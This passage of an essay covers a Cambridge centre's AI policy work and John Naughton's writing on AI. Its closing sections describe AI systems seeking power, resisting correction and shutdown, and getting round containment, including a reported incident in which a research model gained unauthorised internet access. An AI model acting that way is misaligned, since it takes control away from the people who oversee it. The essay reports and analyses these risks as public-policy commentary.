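### Generative AI and the case for a bill

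A year after the audit, the Centre took up generative AI with two other Cambridge bodies, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and ai@cam. Ann Kristin Glenster, the Centre's senior adviser on technology law, and Sam Gilbert, a researcher at the Bennett Institute, wrote *Generative AI* (2023). They advised Britain to give up hope of leading the world in foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other developers build products, and to try to lead in using them instead. They deliberately left out the debate about superintelligence and human extinction, which a government taskforce was already handling.

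Their argument was mostly about money and computing power. Training one model took thousands of processors at about $10,000 each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no suitable clusters in Britain, and the government's planned £900 million supercomputer would not be running before 2026. British venture capital was $31 billion in 2022, against $235 billion in the United States. They thought generative AI was as important as the web, but did not assume it would make the country richer. The digital innovations of the previous fifteen years had made no discernible difference to measured British productivity, and search data suggested people were using ChatGPT mainly for homework and job applications. They therefore proposed tax credits for businesses that adopted the technology, and changes to what schools and universities teach.

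Glenster and Gilbert were less certain about who would profit. They thought it likely that a few dominant providers would emerge and raise their prices, but elsewhere they found it at least plausible that competition would drive prices down and turn foundation models into a commodity. If the first forecast is right, a British company that builds on an American model could end up like a publisher that depends on Facebook. They warned in an appendix that owners of models might gain "gatekeeping power", yet they wanted Britain to lobby the big cloud companies to build clusters in the country. This would let the NHS run models without sending patients' data abroad, but would also increase the country's reliance on companies whose power the Centre was set up to challenge.

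Glenster and Gilbert were firmer on regulation. The government had asked existing regulators to apply broad principles, each in its own field, without new legislation. Glenster and Gilbert feared that regulators would lack the capacity to enforce these principles or would write contradictory rules, and that businesses would have little reason to comply. They wanted an AI Bill that put an ethical framework into law and banned high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure where people's safety was at stake. A central AI office would coordinate the regulators and make sure they enforced the rules. In the news release from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2023), Neff called a bill "vital groundwork" for raising productivity, meaning that people would adopt AI more readily if the law gave them reason to trust it. Naughton had argued for regulation because of what the companies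 were doing to democracy, whether or not it brought economic benefits.

Parliament has not passed such a bill, and Lord Holmes was still asking for one in June 2026. There has been more progress on the advice about computing. In September 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in Britain by 2028, including a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia processors. Several governments were trying to attract the same companies by then, so the brief probably had little influence on Microsoft's decision.

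### A draft law for the workplace

The Centre's other attempt at legislation was narrower and much more detailed. In September 2023 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, set up a taskforce to draft a law on AI at work. Neff co-chaired its advisory committee with Kate Bell of the TUC, and the Centre provided the secretariat. The committee, which included unions, the industry body techUK and MPs from several parties, met three times.

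The Centre's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the bill as co-produced by the TUC, the Centre and a legal consultancy. The TUC credits the Centre with helping to administer the project, and says the policy is the TUC's own. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters wrote the bill. It is therefore better evidence of the Centre's ability to bring people together than of its research.

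Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* attached most of its duties to "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or job applicant. Before using AI in such a decision, an employer would have to assess the risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights, and consult the workforce. It would have to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Workers could demand a personal explanation of a decision that harmed them and have a human reconsider it. Employers could not use emotion recognition against their staff. In a discrimination case, the employer would have to prove that its system had not discriminated, though it would have a defence if it had not built or modified the system and had audited it thoroughly beforehand.

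The bill covers any decision that AI has "taken or supported", so an employer could not escape it by having a manager approve the software's choice. This goes beyond the European rule on fully automated decisions and closes the gap in Naughton's 2018 proposal to the Lords. This breadth would also create a lot of paperwork, because much ordinary recruitment software supports decisions about people. Allen and Masters allowed ministers to exempt the smallest businesses or lighten their duties.

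The TUC published the bill in April 2024 along with a YouGov poll in which 69 per cent of working adults said employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. The law firm Linklaters thought the bill could be influential, but noted in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* that the government had no plans to legislate on AI. Labour won power that July and passed a large Employment Rights Act in December 2025 without the bill's main protections against AI. Parliament had loosened the rules on automated decisions earlier that year.

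### What novelists think

In November 2025 the Centre published research on novelists, an occupation with few employers to regulate. Clementine Collett, a research fellow, surveyed 332 people in British fiction between February and May of that year. The respondents were 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 other publishing professionals. She also held interviews, focus groups and a forum in Cambridge.

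The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reported that 51 per cent of the novelists surveyed thought AI would probably replace their work entirely. Some 39 per cent said it had already reduced their income, partly because there was less of the copywriting and translation work that supports many writers, and 85 per cent expected to earn less in future. Respondents considered romance the most exposed genre. Eighty per cent agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and a third used it themselves, mostly to look things up, but 97 per cent were extremely negative about having it write whole novels.

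These figures measure what writers believe and report about themselves. A novelist who loses commissions cannot always tell whether AI is the cause, and writers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The same caution applies to the 59 per cent who said they knew that AI companies had used their books for training. In March 2025, while the survey was running, *The Atlantic* published a tool for searching a pirate library that Meta had used, which let many writers find their books there. A book's presence in the library strongly suggests that a company copied it, but does not prove that any particular model was trained on it.

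The survey is more reliable on what writers want, because they were reporting their own preferences. The government had proposed letting AI companies mine published work unless the owner opted out. Ninety-three per cent of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out, and 86 per cent of all respondents preferred an opt-in system, in which companies would ask first and pay. In *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, Collett (2025) recommended an opt-in system, detailed disclosure of training data, and AI-free creative writing in schools.

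Publishers responded quickly. Sara Lloyd, who leads on AI at Pan Macmillan, wrote an open letter to the company's authors and illustrators, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, telling them "We hear your fears". In January 2026 Neff chaired a meeting of 20 writers, publishers, parliamentarians and others. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026), they agreed on the principles and wanted to move on to practical matters, such as what a licence would look like. By that spring ministers had dropped the opt-out as their preferred policy but had not adopted the opt-in. Musicians, newspapers and film-makers had campaigned against the opt-out for more than a year, and Collett's survey added figures to a campaign that was already well under way.

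### The funder's dispute with Meta

The Centre describes itself as "an independent team of academic researchers", but its founding donor, Forrest, has sued Meta, one of the companies it studies. In the California lawsuit, he alleges that thousands of fraudulent advertisements on Facebook have used his image since 2019 to promote fake investments. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case, allowing Forrest to try to prove that Meta had been negligent and had itself misused his likeness (Claims Journal, 2024). Forrest had also begun a criminal prosecution of Meta in Western Australia in 2022, but federal prosecutors dropped it in April 2024 for lack of evidence.

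The California case now depends partly on the role of Meta's AI tools. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law of 1996, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Forrest's lawyers argue that Meta's own AI tools reshaped and personalised the advertisements, which would make the company a participant in the fraud. In August 2026 Pitts ruled that Meta had lost or destroyed data that might have shown this. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that he found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), Pitts will tell the jury to assume that Meta's tools helped to create any advertisement for which records are missing. Meta was still expected to seek dismissal under Section 230 by the end of the year.

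The foundation also had a seat on the Centre's advisory board. In 2022 it was held by Sarah Wynn-Williams, the head of the foundation's technology work. She had been a policy executive at Facebook, and in 2025 she published *Careless People*, a hostile memoir of her time there. By March 2024 another Minderoo executive, Emma McDonald, was on the board, according to the Centre's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024). A seat on an advisory board lets a donor hear about plans early and comment on them, though the board does not choose a university's research findings.

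The AI reports show little sign of Forrest's interests. They deal with policing, national policy, working life and fiction, and none is about scam advertising. Some of the work also had other funders. A Rotary Foundation scholarship funded Radiya-Dixit's fellowship, according to a speaker at the launch, *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded Collett's research. Glenster and Gilbert gave Meta some credit, writing that freely available models such as its Llama 2 somewhat reduced the threat of monopoly. The Centre's campaigns for online safety law and for researchers' access to social media data overlap more with Forrest's interests, because both would put pressure on Meta. Naughton was attacking Facebook's business model in print well before Forrest's foundation paid for the Centre.

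### The move in 2026

On 20 July 2026 the Centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, a part of the university that works with companies. The institute announced a new gift of £3 million over three years from the Minderoo Foundation (Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, 2026). Neff remains executive director. The Centre will continue to study democracy and AI governance, but the institute emphasised helping businesses to "navigate the AI transition". Neff had set democratic values against corporate interests in 2021, and companies are now among her Centre's main audiences. This could give its research more practical effect, since companies decide how most AI is used at work, but it may also make campaigns like the one for the TUC's bill more awkward.

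It is unclear whether Naughton still chairs the advisory board. The institute mentioned neither him nor the board in its announcement. His undated profile on the Centre's website, *Professor John Naughton*, still lists him as chair, but it also gives the Centre's old address and email at CRASSH, so it may be out of date. The last dated confirmation that he was chair is the annual report of March 2024.

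## Naughton's writing on AI and its debt to the Cambridge work

While the Centre's researchers were reporting on policing, workplace law and fiction, Naughton was writing newspaper and magazine articles about AI, mainly about who controls it. He usually argued that a few large companies do, extending his argument about platforms. He rarely cited Cambridge research to support this.

### From distraction to danger

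Of Naughton's pieces on AI, his August 2016 *Observer* essay on Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* has the best documented tie to the project, because CRASSH lists it among the project's publications. The book addresses an extreme form of the project's question about automation. Harari argued that intelligence was separating from consciousness, so that algorithms without consciousness could outperform people at most jobs and leave many of them with no economic use.

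Three months after the project's last event, Naughton had less patience with distant predictions. In *Managing the future that's already here*, an extract from a February 2018 *Observer* column posted on his blog, Memex 1.1, he complained that public debate focused on superintelligent machines, although these had been 20 to 50 years away for as long as anyone had worried about them. A conspiracy theorist, he wrote, might wonder whether someone had orchestrated this obsession to distract from the AI already in use, which combined machine learning with big data and belonged to a handful of powerful corporations. The extract shares only its theme with his 2015 talk to the project on corporate power.

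His forecast has aged badly. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is debatable whether that amounts to "human-level general intelligence", his definition of superintelligence, but such intelligence is no longer a distant prospect. He was right about ownership, since a few companies still control the strongest systems.

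He soon took the distant prospect more seriously himself. Naughton, in *Computer Says Go*, reviewed *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He opened by calling the consequences of success the biggest question about AI, and mentioned that Martin Rees and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were studying it. This is a documented reference to Cambridge research, though to a different centre from the one Naughton co-founded a year later. (Naughton's own list of longer pieces dates the review to October 2018. The index of the Literary Review puts it in the October 2019 issue, which must be right, because the book came out on 8 October 2019, according to Gilbey, in *Human Compatible*, a review for Times Higher Education.)

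Russell worries about machines with fixed objectives. Engineers give a machine a goal and judge it by how well it achieves that goal, which works until they leave something important out. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Russell would make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner. Whether it acts or switches itself off, the average result is 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the owner accepts the good one and blocks the bad one, so the average rises to 5 and the machine does better by letting the owner switch it off. That advantage disappears if the machine is already sure whether the action is good, and shrinks if the owner often judges wrongly.

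One of Russell's examples is close to Naughton's work on platforms. Social media companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and Russell argued that the algorithms learned to turn users into people whose clicks were easier to predict. Naughton blamed Facebook's harms on its business model, whereas Russell's explanation does not depend on anyone at Facebook having wanted this result.

### Corporations as superintelligent machines

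Naughton brought the two lines of thought together in December 2021, in an *Observer* column called "Worried about super-intelligent machines? They are already here". He was writing about Russell's Reith lectures, part of an annual BBC series. He called the lectures stunning and set out Russell's fears without disputing them. He then argued that superintelligent machines already exist in the form of corporations. He wrote that the employees of a large corporation have a collective IQ far above any ordinary person's, and often above a government's. He added that a corporation is rich, outlives people, and will do whatever it takes to maximise shareholder value, regardless of the damage to society, democracy or the planet.

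Naughton's example was Facebook. In an internal memo of June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote that connecting people justified all the company's work on growth, including "questionable contact importing practices". Naughton presented this as an unambiguous statement of the company's overriding objective. But when the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said that he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had meant to provoke an argument, and Mark Zuckerberg said that he strongly disagreed with it. Both men had good reason by then to distance themselves from the memo. Still, a company whose executives argue about its purpose is not much like a machine with one fixed goal, and the memo was about growth, not shareholder value.

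The claim about IQ is weaker still. Ten thousand clever people do not make one mind ten thousand times as clever, and large companies regularly make mistakes that some of their own staff saw coming. The comparison does hold in a narrower sense, because a company can pursue a measurable target past the point where it does harm, and there may be no single employee who can stop it.

The idea was circulating well before 2021. The novelist Ted Chiang argued in December 2017 that Silicon Valley's fear of a ruthless AI described its own companies. A few months later Doctorow (2018), a science fiction writer and campaigner, called corporations "colony life-forms that use us like gut-flora" in *Let’s Get Better at Demanding Better from Tech*. He said that stories of AI apocalypse appeal to people because they already live under such creatures, but he thought the warnings about actual AI were foolish.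 Naughton used the same comparison but treated Russell's warning with respect.

David Runciman, his partner in the project, worked out a fuller version in *The Handover* (2023). Runciman starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. He argues that both states and companies are artificial agents, which consist of people but take decisions, own property, run up debts and outlive the people in them. He calls their rise in the modern period a first singularity, borrowing technologists' word for the moment when machines overtake people. Their rise made much of the world richer, healthier and longer-lived, but also gave these agents the means to wage industrial war and strip the planet of resources. AI adds another kind of artificial agent, and Runciman asks whose interests it will serve, given that states and companies may come to find machines more useful than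 citizens or workers.

Naughton and Runciman differ most over the state. In his column, Naughton treats only companies as artificial agents, and he usually wants democratic governments to restrain them. Runciman treats governments as artificial agents too, with their own momentum, and notes that companies exist only because state law allows them to. His view is more useful for thinking about AI because governments are the customers for some of its most dangerous uses, such as weapons and mass surveillance. It also allows for the benefits of AI, which Naughton leaves out of his column.

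No document shows that the idea passed between the two men. Naughton named neither Runciman nor the project in the column, which appeared almost two years before *The Handover*. Runciman had been writing about whether groups can be persons since his first book, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), so the two could easily have discussed the idea while they ran the project, but Naughton could just as easily have picked it up from Chiang or Doctorow.

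### A race, a wave and a republic

On 7 May 2023 the *Observer* published two contrasting pieces by Naughton. One was about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI. Hinton's immediate fear was that fake text, pictures and video would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. He also described an AI system starting to set its own objectives, such as gaining power, which Taylor (2023) reported as a nightmare scenario in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’ where artificial intelligence begins*.

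Naughton took Hinton seriously but was scornful about the industry. More than 27,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Naughton compared the letter to the sermon he gave his cats each morning about being kind to garden birds. Hinton also thought a halt was unlikely. According to MIT Sloan, he said that under capitalism nobody could stop Google competing with Microsoft. The organisers of the project's 2017 conference on corporate power had asked whether a nation state could regulate such companies at all, and Naughton was still pessimistic.

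The other piece, whose headline was about challenging the idea that technology equals progress, was a review of *Power and Progress* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The book covers a thousand years. Better farming in medieval Europe paid for cathedrals while most peasants stayed poor, and British factory workers waited decades for industrialisation to raise their wages. Gains spread more widely once workers had unions and votes, and once new industries created tasks for workers as well as replacing them with machines. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that people with power choose the direction of technology, and that others can force them to choose differently.

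This argument is very close to the project's plan to study new technology through historical comparison, and closest to Frank Pasquale's 2017 lecture on automation that improves people's work. The similarity does not establish a debt, because Acemoglu and Johnson reached their conclusions through their own research in economic history. The project may have helped make Naughton receptive to those conclusions. His two pieces from that Sunday are hard to reconcile, since one describes a race that nobody can stop and the other a direction that people can choose.

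He returned to the problem that August in a review of *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Suleyman predicted that AI and synthetic biology would spread quickly and cheaply to almost everyone, and asked how societies could contain them, that is, monitor, limit and if necessary shut them down. Naughton began with the title, writing that technological determinists, who believe that technology drives history, love waves because nobody can argue with one. Suleyman denied being a determinist, but Naughton thought he sometimes sounded like one.

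Naughton's objection to determinism connects his writing on AI to the Cambridge work. The Centre's founding programme included research on determinism, and he had made the same complaint about Philip Howard's *Pax Technica*, the book behind the project's last event. But the complaint was his own and older than the Centre. Suleyman's book also contains evidence for Naughton's view of companies. After Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to turn it into a partly independent company with a public purpose, and failed. If people so senior could not change the terms on which Google held their technology, outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's good intentions.

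By March 2025 the concern had shifted to companies and governments acting together. In an essay for the *Observer*, Naughton reviewed *The Technological Republic*, by Alexander Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. They accused Silicon Valley of wasting its talent on advertising and photo-sharing, and wanted its engineers to build AI weapons for the United States and its allies before rivals did. According to Naughton's headline, if the best defence against AI is more AI, the industry may have reached its "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb.

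The essay returns to the theme of the project's last event. Howard's pact left governments weaker, whereas Karp and Zamiska want the firms to serve the state. Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, would profit from that arrangement.

### The columns of 2026

In spring 2026 Naughton published a piece in the *Observer* on ten metaphors for AI. It prompted Making Science Public's *Is ‘cultural technology’ a metaphor for AI?* (2026), a blog post about the idea that AI, like writing or print, is a way of passing on what people already know. That idea is related to the comparison with Gutenberg that the project started from.

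In *What links AI and JMW Turner?*, published in June, Naughton (2026) drew his own metaphor for AI from Turner's 1844 painting of a steam engine coming out of the mist over Maidenhead bridge. Turner painted a hare on the track, now too faint to see, and Naughton compared humanity to the hare. The viewer also stands in the engine's path. Naughton attributed the certainty that AI is "coming for us all" to ruling elites, but by the end he wrote in his own voice that something was coming and nobody could make out what. He had teased Suleyman for using the image of an oncoming wave, but an oncoming train is just as deterministic an image.

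The column's more interesting claim is that AI is worse than the train because people cannot see inside it. Naughton wrote that all AIs are by nature black boxes, with opacity built into their architecture. Pasquale, the project's visiting fellow in 2017, had made the phrase familiar in *The Black Box Society*, but he was mainly attacking companies for hiding how they scored and ranked people, which the law could make them disclose. Naughton meant a problem that disclosure would not solve, since the engineers cannot fully understand the system either. He cited no Cambridge work. His "all" is too strong, because experts can explain some systems, the kind that Luger had favoured in 2018. He was broadly right about the large models that worry people most, though this point does not fit easily with his habit of tracing the dangers of technology to its owners.

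Naughton returned to the owners and their admirers in his October column, which he reproduced on his blog in *Monday 19 October, 2026*, under the headline "Women increasingly see AI for what it is: mansplaining on a global scale". The column begins with a *Wired* article by Alessandra Ram, whose husband works for an AI company. She compared his language model to their baby because both kept the couple up at 2am. Naughton admitted that her evidence was mostly anecdotal. He then discussed an Oxford study of why women use generative AI less than men. The study found that people who worried about its effects on mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs tended to use it less, and that this link was stronger among women, especially younger women who were at ease with technology. Naughton concluded that these women had made a grown-up assessment of its harms and benefits.

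The study supports part of that, since it counts against the idea that women avoid AI because they lack skill or confidence. But it found an association, so some women may have formed their worries after deciding not to use the technology. It also cannot show whose judgement of the risks is correct. Neff's 2022 report on AI and women's working lives would have been an obvious source, but Naughton used *Wired*, Oxford and one of his own columns from 2021 instead.

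### Would curbing the companies be enough?

Many researchers who fear losing control of AI would accept nearly everything Naughton has written about technology companies and still think he had missed the main danger. *If anyone builds it everyone dies*, a review in BJGP Life, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence describes AIs as grown rather than built. These researchers argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but don't choose its goals directly and can't check them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system has reasons to seek power and resist correction whatever its goal. As it becomes more capable, it also gets better at finding ways round restrictions. Their argument doesn't depend on a profit motive, so a charity, university or democratic government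 that trained the same model in the same way would face the same danger.

Naughton suspected in 2018 that talk of superintelligence suits the industry, but that does not answer this, because a company can profit from publicising a real danger. *Doctorow’s reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* makes the same point against Doctorow's more recent work, granting that AI companies may gain from talk of catastrophe but denying that this shows the risk is made up.

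Those who blame corporate power have a better reply, that motives decide how much risk a developer takes. Competition affects how long a company tests a model, how much access it gives the model and whether it stops when something goes wrong. Hinton himself attributed the race to the rivalry between Google and Microsoft. Commercial pressure is therefore one of the causes of the danger. Naughton told the Lords in 2018 that dominance was the problem, but breaking up a dominant AI company could create more competitors and speed up the race, unless limits on training applied to all of them.

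Naughton has not set out a full answer to the loss-of-control argument in these pieces. He reported it fairly in 2021 and then changed the subject to companies. His closest recent comment is a short blog note, *Friday 6 November, 2026*, recommending an essay by Erik Larson about the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Larson argued that when an AI system does something supposedly unexpected, people should begin with technical questions about its prompt, objective, tools, permissions and the limits on its search. Naughton called the essay the best overview he had seen. On this reading, a model that breaks into a computer is pursuing a goal people gave it, using permissions people left open, rather than acting on a will to escape, and those people are responsible.

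A recent incident at OpenAI partly fits that reading. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then removed live internet access from frontier training and set up a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address Larson's questions about permissions. But OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which makes sense only if models can find gaps that engineers miss. Russell's difficulty therefore applies to the question of how the designers limited the search, because they could not list everything in advance.

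The incident also fits poorly with Naughton's picture of companies as doing whatever it takes to maximise shareholder value. Such a company would probably not have stopped its most important work for eleven days, though it might have done so to avoid a costlier accident. Still, OpenAI paused after a failure, for a small fraction of the six months that the signatories of 2023 had wanted, and decided for itself when to resume. Breaking up the company would not have secured the model, but an outside regulator with the power to approve the restart would have dealt with both complaints.

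On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The share of staff who hold these views is unknown, but those who do are more worried about the models' behaviour than about their employers' greed. Their concerns also show a limit of the comparison between companies and machines, because people in a company can object, resign or talk to a reporter, though this may not change what the company does. About 1,300 employees of Western AI companies have signed a statement asking the American government to help them pace AI progress, which suggests that they doubt their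 employers will slow down on their own.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that this would not make a model safe. If that is right, much of the law Naughton has recommended would apply too late, because competition and consumer law mostly apply once a company is selling something. His 2018 rule on human oversight or accountability would also apply too late unless it covered a model's training as well as its use, and holding someone responsible afterwards would be little help if nobody could switch the system off.
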